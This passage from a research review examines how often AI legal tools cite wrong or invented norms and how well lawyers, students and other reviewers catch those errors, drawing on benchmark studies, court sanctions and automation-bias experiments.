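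The judge was GPT-5.4, which was also the model with the best citation score. Manrique and colleagues checked whether it favoured its own answers and found the reverse. It scored GPT-5.4's answers 0.70 points lower than the human team did, and the other models' answers an average of 0.48 points lower. But that comparison used the overall scores and only about 21 answers per model. The judge may still have overlooked citation mistakes that it would also have made itself, so the 90.3% deserves more caution than the gap between the strong and weak models.

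### Newer models and tools that search

The Colombian test measured memory, and a system that searches the statutes first should cite fewer wrong articles. Models also change quickly, though not always for the better. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT between late 2023 and late 2025. They checked more than 8,000 case citations in legal databases and counted those that matched no real case or carried another case's name. The early GPT-3.5 models made one of these errors in around 25% of citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The newer models also cited more cases per document, including less famous ones, which take longer to check.

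Writers still often quote a Stanford study of commercial research tools that first appeared in 2024. Several providers had claimed that their tools avoided hallucinations because they retrieved real legal sources before answering. The published version, *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. According to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024), Lexis+ AI answered 65% of queries correctly and hallucinated on 17%, while Westlaw's tool answered 42% correctly and hallucinated on 33%.

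Those numbers are now out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the researchers last updated that version in May 2024, before LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released a new CoCounsel in August 2025. The researchers also saw the tools' responses change during the study.

A later test is more relevant to proposed norms because it looked at statutes. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) put 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance rules in US states to survey tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis and to STARA, a research system that some of the researchers had helped to develop. The questions came from a set used by Hariri and Ho, for which lawyers at the US Department of Labor had compiled the answers.

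| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The two commercial tools have similar accuracy, but their errors would pose different problems for a reviewer. Westlaw had a precision of 50%, so half of its "yes" answers were wrong. A lawyer can find many of these errors of commission by opening the cited section. For Alaska, for instance, the tool reported a power to deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefit and cited unrelated sections. Lexis+ AI made fewer such errors but missed 71% of the rules. A state absent from its list may have no such rule, or the tool may have missed it, so a lawyer would have to research the absent states to find the omissions.

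The comparison is somewhat uneven. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to shorten the background they included. They also corrected the answer key only where STARA disagreed with it, and similar corrections might have raised the commercial tools' scores too.

The corrections exposed omissions by the government's lawyers. The Department's survey listed ten states with laws that let unemployed people keep their benefits while they start a business. STARA found nine of those and five more that the lawyers had missed. Teams of federal attorneys spend more than six months on the survey, so even specialists with plenty of time can overlook provisions when nothing directs them to the right place.

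These studies cannot be combined into one trend. Williams points out that each study he reviewed tested particular tools on a particular task at one point in time. A lawyer who wants to know how often a current tool proposes the wrong norm in, say, Colombian tax law will have to test that tool on that law.

### *Leiske v. Kidd*: a correction that left the error in place

A reviewer can also correct the visible part of an error and leave the legal mistake standing. This happened in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery. On January 27, 2026, the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used an AI tool to revise the text and had not verified the citations before filing. He also filed a corrected brief.

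Will, the judge in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (2026), describes the correction in a letter to counsel. The lawyer had deleted the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements. The corrected brief still cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the idea that fiduciaries almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with those of the entities they serve. Will found no such idea in *Perconti*, which concerns the use of company funds for personal benefit. When the defendants objected again, the lawyer replied that his authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced", but *Perconti*, though real, did not support his argument.

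Deleting the quotation marks made the error harder to find. Anyone can search a decision for a quoted sentence and see within seconds that it is missing, but rejecting a paraphrase requires reading the decision and judging what it stands for. A proposed norm usually comes with a paraphrase, and an edit that makes the explanation more cautious can remove the only part that a quick search would have shown to be false.

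Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. He gave the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal, and filed the brief without checking the authorities himself. In November 2026, Will ordered him to pay $2,500. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) gives the same sum. She did not penalise the firm, which had a written review policy and had trained more than 200 employees. Despite the policy and the two people assigned to check the citations, the errors reached the court, and the opposing lawyers found them. A reviewer in an advice centre or a government office usually has no opponent to find such errors.

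### Relevance and second opinions

Reviewers without time to read every source may rely on shortcuts, such as checking how directly an answer addresses the question. Manrique and colleagues tested this shortcut by having a language model rate the relevancy of 11,055 written answers to their questions, then comparing the ratings with the answers' correctness scores. The correlation was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Qwen2.5 72B had the highest average relevancy of the 15 models but was among the less accurate.

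If the question is which article applies, an answer that names the wrong article addresses it just as directly as one that names the right article. The researchers draw the same conclusion about fluent writing, although they measured relevance. They also found that the models answered simple questions in denser, more technical prose than the experts did, which a hurried reader could mistake for expertise.

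Another shortcut is to compare the proposed norm with a second model's answer. If that answer is right, the disagreement alerts the reviewer to an error. This fails when both models make the same mistake, which Manrique and colleagues found happens often. On multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, the models that erred chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Questions that only one or two models got wrong may inflate that figure, but a second result supports it. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, fewer than the best single model. Agreement between models is weak evidence that a proposed norm is correct.

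A model that looks up sources can do more than one that answers from memory. Liu and colleagues built a set of 1,300 legal excerpts with 4,499 citations. Of these citations, 1,107 contained an error, and the researchers had planted most of the errors. GPT-5 with search tools found 84.4% of the bad citations, including 83.2% of those that misrepresented what a case decided but only 52.8% of those with a wrong page number. Its F1 score of 55% implies that only about two in five of its warnings were justified. That proportion would probably be lower in ordinary filings, where errors are rarer.

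The researchers planted errors only in citations that appeared in the text. They took their error categories from mistakes that courts had discussed, and they never removed an exception from an excerpt to see whether the checker would notice. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the checker catches omissions.

### Frequency, severity and detectability

How much an error matters depends on how often the system makes it (frequency), how much harm it does if it gets through (severity), and how likely the reviewer is to catch it (detectability). An error can rank high on one of these and low on another. In the Colombian test, invented norms were rare, and a reviewer can catch them by looking them up. They can seriously harm the lawyer who files them but have little effect on the outcome of the case, as in *Leiske v. Kidd*, where the plaintiffs still won the fee dispute.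 A missed exception can reverse the outcome and leave no sign in the output.

Court decisions are a poor guide to how common different errors are. Hicks cites a public database of more than 2,000 decisions worldwide that involve AI-fabricated material, but an error enters such a database only after someone has noticed it, so errors that are hard to see will be underrepresented.

Frequency and detectability combine in a simple formula:

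remaining error rate = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The catch rate is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects or corrects. Suppose two tools each make 100 proposals. The first is wrong 20 times, mostly because the norm does not exist or is plainly misstated, and the reviewer catches 90% of the errors, leaving 20 × 0.1 = 2. The second is wrong five times, mostly because it misses exceptions, and the reviewer catches 40%, leaving 5 × 0.6 = 3, so the more accurate tool leaves more errors in the finished work.

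When errors differ in kind, the number left after review has to be calculated separately for each kind and then added up. With the average Colombian figures, 100 citations contain 1.6 invented norms and 45.2 real but wrong ones. A reviewer who catches every invented norm and half of the real but wrong ones leaves 22.6 errors. Raising the catch rate for real but wrong norms to 90% leaves about 4.5. Better detection of invented norms would not reduce the total, because the reviewer already catches them all.

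The formula assumes that the reviewer replaces each rejected norm with the right one and never rejects a correct proposal. Mistakes of either kind add to the total. A missing exception has no citation to count, so the error rate for omissions must be the share of cases in which the system left out a provision that mattered. The catch rate must come from reviewers who faced the same kinds of error. A lawyer who catches nearly every invented article in a test may still miss most omitted exceptions, and a single catch rate for both would make the review look safer than it is.

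## Do legal reviewers catch wrong suggestions?

In the most detailed legal experiment so far, law students who reviewed an AI system's recommendations on court files caught most of the wrong ones, but accepted some where unaided students got the answer right. Lawyers had settled the applicable law before that experiment began, and no published experiment seems to measure how often lawyers notice that a system has proposed the wrong norm. Any estimate of that rate has to rely on related evidence about judges, child-welfare staff, law students and doctors.

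### Why people follow wrong advice

Psychologists studied automation bias long before language models existed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises an influential 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which covered aviation, medicine and the military. They distinguished complacency, a tendency to rely on automated advice, from bias, a tendency to adopt it without checking it independently. They explained both by how people divide their attention. A person with several tasks gives less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling.

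*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites studies in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance. Over-reliance also varied with users' experience and their confidence in their own decisions. Being accountable to others for a decision reduced the bias, which is mildly encouraging for law, where an opponent or a judge may read the result. But accountability may not be enough, since the lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd* had every reason to expect that kind of scrutiny.

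The terms "omission error" and "commission error" also appear in this literature, but they refer to mistakes by the user. Users commit an omission error when they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, and a commission error when they act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. A reviewer who approves Article 10 in the deposit example makes both errors by acting on the wrong article and failing to look for Article 12, which the system did not mention.

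De-Arteaga and colleagues note that how much people rely on a system also depends on how accurate they have seen it to be and how accurate others say it is. This is sensible up to a point. If a tool is wrong once in 50 proposals and a full check takes ten minutes, the reviewer spends more than eight hours checking for each error found. Few people continue to do full checks when the first forty find no errors.

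Experience with an AI tool can mislead lawyers when its mistakes go undiscovered. John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students, and those who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 among those who had never encountered one. The survey collected self-reports at a single point in time, so careful students may simply find more fabrications. If bad experiences do make people more careful, only the errors they discover can have that effect. A lawyer who approves a norm and never learns of an exception to it will count the tool's advice as correct.

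### Why people reject good advice

The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. In a 2015 experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw an algorithm and a human forecaster make the same error lost confidence in the algorithm faster. Giving users some control over the output reduces the aversion.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that whether people show automation bias or aversion depends partly on the type of task. Researchers have found automation bias mostly in diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle know the correct answer, and aversion mostly in forecasts of what people will do, where everyone is sometimes wrong. Choosing a norm is closer to diagnosis because the reviewer can read the statute, so over-reliance is probably the greater danger. The comparison is imperfect, since experts can disagree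 about which norm applies even after they have read everything.

Lawyers can also be too suspicious. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024) asked 33 lawyers and 42 law students to rate two documents in which a debtor acknowledges a debt. People had written both documents, and both met the requirements of the Czech Civil Code. Each participant saw one document labelled as AI-generated and the other as human-crafted, and the researchers swapped the labels between two groups.

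On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave documents an average correctness rating of 4.69 when they were labeled human-written and 4.21 when they were labeled AI-generated. Thirty-five participants rated the document labeled human-written as more correct, 7 rated the one labeled AI-generated higher, and 33 rated them equally. The label seemed to affect students more than lawyers, who gave average ratings of 4.55 under the human label and 4.24 under the AI label, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

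The participants' comments show that the label changed how they judged the document's writing. Whenever they mentioned the statutory requirements, they said that the document met them, whichever label it carried. Their complaints were about wording, style and missing detail. One participant praised the longer document, under its human label, as "more expertly worded than an automated document".

Stanford University (2026) reports a study in which law professors wrote 40 contract-law questions of the kind students ask after class, answered them, and then judged answers without labels showing which came from AI. The AI systems performed about as well as the best professor. The two studies used different tasks, so labels alone cannot explain their different results, but together they suggest that a lawyer's opinion of AI-written text depends partly on whether the lawyer knows its source.

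The Czech study is evidence that reviewers may undervalue a correct norm proposed by AI. Harasta and colleagues planted no errors, so the study does not show that suspicious reviewers catch more of them. A reviewer may feel thorough after rewriting the AI's clumsy sentences and still leave the wrong article of law in place.

### Two rates for appropriate reliance

In 2023 Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of rates that take account of what a person would have decided without the advice, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets them out. A participant first answers alone, then sees the advice and answers again. The researcher then calculates:

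relative AI reliance = cases where right advice corrected a wrong first answer ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

relative self-reliance = cases where a right first answer survived wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Suppose a lawyer decides which norm governs each of 100 cases, sees a system's proposal, and decides again. The figures are invented.

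| Lawyer's first answer | System's proposal | Cases | Right after seeing the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 75%, and relative self-reliance is 6/10, or 60%. The lawyer ends with 81 right answers, compared with 70 without the system and 80 for the system alone. The tool helps overall, even though its wrong suggestions lead the lawyer to abandon four correct answers.

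Neither rate includes the cases in the last row. If the lawyer accepts the system's proposal in all ten of those cases, the lawyer catches only 6 of the 20 wrong proposals. That catch rate of 30% is half the relative self-reliance. The difference matters for missed exceptions. When nothing in the main provision points to the exception, the lawyer and the system may well both miss it for that reason, and the case falls in the last row.

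*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested people on questions from the US law-school admission test, also divides the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. In the example, this ratio is 75% ÷ 40%, or about 1.9. A ratio of 1 would mean that the lawyer followed wrong advice as often as right advice, as a lawyer who blindly trusted the advice would.

These measures are far from standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the field, found 10 studies that used relative AI reliance and 9 that used relative self-reliance, while 13 reported over-reliance more simply, as agreement with incorrect advice. The two-answer method also makes people commit to an answer before they see the advice, whereas a lawyer reviewing a machine's proposals usually sees the proposal first. Rates from such experiments may therefore be too favourable.

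### The default-judgment trial

Worledge and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing two separate groups. They recruited 66 law students to review debt cases from the Los Angeles court, with or without the Default Assistant. The session lasted four hours and began with 80 minutes of training. A court research attorney who specialises in default judgments helped design the training, in which the students practised on acceptable and defective cases and received printed reference materials. The researchers then randomly split the students into the two groups and sent them to separate rooms.

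Each student reviewed 12 randomly assigned cases and decided whether each case satisfied seven legal requirements. Both groups used a website with the same case files, checklist and ten-minute countdown for each case. The only difference was that one group also saw the assistant's recommendations, with citations to the files. When time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied.

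Under this last rule, running out of time counted as an acceptance. Most cases satisfied most requirements, so slow students usually got a correct answer by default, but any defect they hadn't reached counted as a miss.

The analysis covers 204 evaluations in each group. These came from 168 cases that Worledge and colleagues had held back for testing, some of which they randomly chose for review by more than one student in the same group. Sixty-six students with 12 cases each could have produced 792 reviews, but the analysis includes only 408 across both groups, and the paper does not explain the gap. One possible explanation is that reviews without a partner in the other group were dropped, since the analysis compares paired reviews.

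The aided students' average accuracy was about 5.3 percentage points higher, a relative gain of 6.0%. They were 25.9% faster, saving 12.8 seconds per requirement. Their confidence was 2.2 points higher out of 100, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between the two groups.

| Requirement | Unaided students | Aided students | Assistant alone | Reduction in errors | Time saved |
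|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim filed in time | 78% | 88% | 87% | 47%* | 34%* |
| Balance when the original creditor wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 62%* | 30%* |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 48%* | 31%* |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 44% | 18% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 60% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 57% | 30%* |
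| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 5% | 24%* |

Accuracy improved most on the first three requirements, where the reviewer has to search many pages for a date, a sum or an address. The assistant was good at finding these, and a student could confirm them quickly.

### Did the aided students catch more defects?

Reviewers can become more accurate without catching more of the defects in a file. On the first requirement in the table, the published figures imply that unaided students wrongly rejected about 42 sound claims and missed three defects, while aided students wrongly rejected about 23 and missed one. Nearly all of the improvement on that requirement came from rejecting fewer sound claims.

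The number of defects caught can be worked out from the published recall figures:

| Requirement | Defects | Caught by unaided students | Caught by aided students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim filed in time | 32 | 29 | 31 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Balance when the original creditor wrote off the debt | 14 | 11 | 12 |
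| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **89** | **67** | **75** |

The other two requirements had no defects. Across the five that did, unaided students caught about 75% of defects and aided students caught 84%, but six of the eight additional catches came from one requirement, whether the plaintiff was now asking for more than in the original complaint. Worledge and colleagues describe the change on that requirement as one or two cases, though their percentages imply six. On the remaining four requirements, the aided students caught 58 defects and the unaided students 56. Different students may have caught the same defect, which would weaken the evidence further.

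Defects serious enough to defeat a claim were rare. There were 11, of which unaided students caught eight and aided students nine.

Even the unaided students were stricter than the court. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court had rejected none on the grounds the researchers examined, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. The students had a checklist and more time per case than the court's attorneys. Worledge and colleagues think the students' strictness left the assistant less room to help than it would have in the court. That is plausible, but reviewers who already approve nearly everything might respond differently to a tool that usually recommends approval.

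### How often did the students follow wrong recommendations?

To measure over-reliance, Worledge and colleagues counted the wrong recommendations that the aided student accepted when the unaided student got the requirement right. They found a few such cases on several requirements. Overall, aided students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and they gained more from following correct recommendations than they lost from following incorrect ones.

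The paper shows the counts only in a chart, but the assistant's accuracy implies roughly 100 wrong recommendations among the 1,428 analyzed, ranging from about 4 on the sworn declaration to about 27 on the date of last payment. So "most" means most of about 100 mistakes overall, and most of only a handful on some requirements.

The comparison is also between different students, so an aided student might not have got a requirement right alone even if an unaided student did. A careless student who would have missed the defect anyway therefore counts as over-reliant, just like a good student whom the assistant misled.

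Students who used the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, which suggests that they didn't approve everything it recommended. The differences are small, and the researchers don't claim that they are statistically significant, but the results are consistent with the finding that the students and the assistant made partly different mistakes.

### How far the trial carries over to choosing a norm

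Because the seven requirements were settled in advance, the assistant could be wrong about whether a document proved the date of the last payment, but not about whether that date mattered. In the deposit example, this would be like checking how long the letting had lasted with Article 12 already on the checklist. The trial therefore tested how well the students checked facts against known norms, but not the choice of norm.

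Worledge and colleagues recommend looking for gains in tasks where a person can verify an answer faster than produce one. For example, finding a date in a 55-page file takes minutes, but confirming it takes seconds. Confirming that no exception exists means redoing much of the research, so a tool can save time on that check mainly by encouraging the reviewer to skip it.

The trial contains one small hint of this. The chain of ownership was the requirement that called for substantial additional reasoning, and the time saved on it was smaller and not statistically significant. Both groups caught three of its six defects.

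The catch rate may also be different in actual court use. The students were new to debt cases, while court staff often have months of experience and feedback from judges. The students also used the assistant for only one session, which was too short for a long run of correct recommendations to make them complacent. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court, which could show whether the catch rate falls.

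### Reviewers with information of their own

Judges have for years received algorithmic risk scores that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear in court. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research and finds that the scores have had modest effects at most. The first randomised trial in a real court tested a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in 1,891 cases. Judges who received its recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Their rates of wrongly lenient and wrongly strict decisions did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool.

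The review also cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in response to an algorithm's advice in only 7% of cases. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies found less incarceration after courts introduced risk tools, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. A study of sentencing in Virginia found that the influence of risk scores declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance and should ease fears of automation bias.

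The 70% figure does not fully support that conclusion. A judge who follows a recommendation may have reached the same view independently, and a trial that finds no average effect may include good and bad changes that offset each other. Frequent overrides don't demonstrate skill either. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse, partly because they detained too many defendants with out-of-state addresses, even though such addresses predicted little.

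This evidence is only somewhat reassuring for proposed norms. A risk score is a numerical prediction, and an experienced judge has a view of the defendant before seeing it. A proposed norm comes with a written argument, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* points out that a language model's fluent explanations make its advice seem more credible. A lawyer working in an unfamiliar field may also have no view of their own to weigh against the advice.

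Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided rarer evidence because their tool made real errors. Call workers there decide whether a report of possible neglect or abuse needs an investigation. From August 2016, a computer model gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. The county later discovered that a fault had fed the model some incorrect inputs, often zeros in place of real values, which made some of the scores wrong.

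De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen, using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. The system marked the highest-risk reports as mandatory investigations, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close one. Workers investigated 66% of all reports marked mandatory, but 57% of those marked by mistake. The correction was clearer when scores were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% when the true score was higher, and around 30% otherwise.

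The workers overrode many of the wrong scores, but they still used the tool. Reports that warranted the mandatory mark led to an investigation 58% of the time before the tool's introduction and 71% afterwards.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think two conditions helped. The workers could still hear the call and open the county's records, which held the correct information even when the model had received a zero. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. The study was retrospective and not a designed experiment, so it cannot show how much either condition contributed. Most of the scoring errors were also small.

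Both conditions may be missing when a lawyer reviews proposed norms. The lawyer has the facts of the case, which are like the call, but a lawyer who reads only the cited article does not consult the rest of the code, which is the equivalent of the county's records. Lawyers who begin their careers with these tools may also have less practice at finding the law without them. The result therefore applies best to experienced specialists who already know the neighbouring provisions.

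### When the selection is the problem

Advice can mislead without containing a false statement. In *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked 94 students with advanced training in criminal law to sentence the defendants in four Chinese cases. The students saw the facts, the relevant law and six similar cases. The similar cases were all real, but the researchers chose ones that leaned towards light sentences for one group, ones that leaned towards harsh sentences for another, and a balanced mixture for a control group. The analysis excluded five students who had finished implausibly fast.

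| Crime | Average sentence, light selection (months) | Balanced selection | Harsh selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 6.7 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| Robbery | 32.9 | 37.1 | 49.6 |
| Rape | 30.5 | 34.0 | 38.7 |
| Murder | 136.5 | 135.1 | 161.5 |

The harsh selection produced significantly longer sentences than the balanced one for robbery, rape and murder. The light selection made no significant difference. The researchers made twelve comparisons, and the results for robbery and rape are weak enough that chance could account for one of them.

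In the injury case, ten students chose supervision or short detention, the lightest penalties available. Six of them had seen the harsh selection, four the balanced one and none the light one. In interviews, all ten said that the retrieved cases had influenced them, and some explained that the defendant's conduct looked mild by comparison. The same list could therefore lead some readers to harsher penalties and others to lighter ones, which makes its influence hard to predict or correct.

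The students knew the offence and the relevant code provisions from the start, so this study did not test the choice of norm either. A criminal sentence also varies by degree, whereas a norm either applies or doesn't. Still, the finding is relevant to systems that return a ranked list of provisions. The selection can steer the reviewer even if every article in the list is genuine and accurately quoted, for example if the list includes Articles 10 and 11 but omits Article 12.

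### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

The direct way to measure how often reviewers catch wrong suggestions is to give them advice that the researchers know is wrong. Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 do this with legally trained people, and none appears to have given practising lawyers or judges a deliberately wrong norm. Worledge and colleagues come closest, but they relied on mistakes their AI assistant happened to make.

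Most legal experiments measure whether AI makes the work better or faster, not whether reviewers catch its errors. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a 2026 randomised study of about 100 law students. Those who used AI to synthesise legal materials did 50% to 70% better than those who did not, and they kept an advantage in the next stage, when everyone worked without it. In the last stage, everyone used AI to revise a memo, which often improved weak drafts but made some strong ones worse. The damage to strong drafts looks like over-reliance, since those students gave up part of a better analysis. But the study did not plant known errors, so it does not measure how often students catch wrong suggestions.

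Reports from practice show that reviewers sometimes miss errors, but they don't give a catch rate either. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, notes that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings after litigants pointed out nonexistent allegations, misstated case outcomes and invented quotations. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), public defenders describe misleading summaries of real authorities as harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One had asked commercial research tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer sounded reasonable and cited a case, but the lawyer read the case and found that the answer misdescribed it.

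Outside law, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, went further by giving education experts identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate score. They randomly varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient, and whether it was labelled as coming from a person or from AI. A legal version could give lawyers the same facts and the same wrong article, and vary whether the suggestion is attributed to a person or to AI. That would show whether the distrust Harasta and colleagues found helps lawyers catch real mistakes.

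The best comparison comes from medicine, where doctors must also match facts to a body of professional knowledge. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both reliance rates. Forty-six physicians answered questions alone and then with advice from a language model, giving 736 pairs of answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The advice came with sources, and the physicians judged whether each source supported the advice.

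| | Advice without a supporting source | Advice with a supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice corrects a wrong first answer | 34% | 77% |
| Right first answer survives wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

When the physicians saw no support for a wrong answer, they almost always kept their own correct one. When a source seemed to support the wrong answer, they gave up a correct answer about two-thirds of the time. The ratio of following right advice to following wrong advice was about 4.3 without apparent support and 1.2 with it, which is close to blind trust. The researchers did not assign the supporting sources at random, so some of the difference may have arisen because the wrong answers with apparent support were more plausible.

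In the default-judgment trial, by contrast, students also had citations and caught most of the mistakes. The most likely explanation is that their citations could prove more. A page that gives the date of the last payment establishes what the file says about that date, whereas a medical source can support an answer in general and still not fit the patient. A proposed norm is closer to the medical case, because a quotation from Article 10 can be accurate even when Article 10 does not apply.

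## Which ways of presenting a proposed norm help the reviewer?

A review screen can save a lawyer from looking things up, but it can also leave out the provision that decides the case. Developers choose how much to quote, how much to explain and which alternatives to show. Most experiments on these choices come from outside law, and none of those below tested lawyers choosing between competing norms. So they are better evidence of how people treat machine advice than of how many legal errors lawyers would catch with a particular screen.

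### Finding the quotes before writing the answer

Some systems write the answer and its citations together, and others write the answer and then look for sources to support it. The Default Assistant, the Los Angeles court tool, finds the quotes first. Worledge and colleagues describe the process:

1. Software converts the scanned case file to text and stores it page by page. For each question, such as whether the complaint states the date of the last payment, it retrieves the four or ten pages that match best.
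2. A language model copies out the passages and tables it needs to answer the question.
3. Conventional software looks for each passage in the original file, allowing for small differences. It replaces the model's copy with the exact text and discards any passage it cannot find.
4. The model receives the remaining quotes and recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation that cites them.

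Worledge and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Slobodkin and colleagues in which finding the evidence before writing the answer led to fewer unsupported claims than writing the answer and citations together. The court trial compared the whole assistant with no assistant, so it does not show how much finding the evidence first contributed to the result.

A system for statutes could look for the quotes in an official edition of the code, discard invented articles and correct misquoted ones. It could still quote too little, such as only one of the two conditions in the Massachusetts exclusion of short lettings. Showing the whole subsection with the quote marked would reduce that risk. The method does not help when the system has chosen the wrong provision, as with Article 10 in the deposit example.

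### Explanations and evidence

Most systems also give a reason for each proposal. In experiments, giving reasons has often made people more willing to accept wrong advice.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. Crowd workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the US law-school admission test. On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84% of the time and unaided workers 82%. Workers who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation 88%.

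The explanations made little difference overall because they made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, explanations made people less accurate on the beer reviews and law-school questions but more accurate on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes there. For the law-school questions, a researcher wrote a short argument for each wrong option in the same style as the arguments for the right ones. A language model does much the same when it justifies the wrong article.

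*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. In the paper's maze example, the AI's answer is that a route to the exit exists, and its explanation is a drawing of that route. Anyone can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall. A list of the features that influenced the AI would not allow this check.

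Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answers and confidence scores had the same effect without explanations. Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves, after the results were published, so this supports their theory less strongly than a new experiment would. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites similar evidence from five experiments with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

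The text of Article 12 can prove that an exception exists, but no quotation can prove that there is none. Likewise, a drawn route that crosses a wall of the maze does not prove that no other route exists.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of explanations from that of sources. They gave 308 US adults difficult factual questions along with a fictional AI's answers, some right and some wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

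| What came with the answer | People agreed with right answers | People agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Participants often found the wrong answers more plausible because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Sources alone helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, although people still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong ones. People who received both sources and an explanation accepted wrong answers about as often as those who received neither.

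Participants opened a source in only 22% to 28% of cases. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

People seem to read more of the evidence when they don't have to leave the screen. In an experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 crowd workers assessed an AI's verdicts on factual claims and could open two evidence documents beside each verdict. About 64% opened both documents for every claim. The share was 83% among people who saw no written explanation and 55% and 57% in the two groups that did, so people seem to have relied on the explanations in place of reading some of the evidence.

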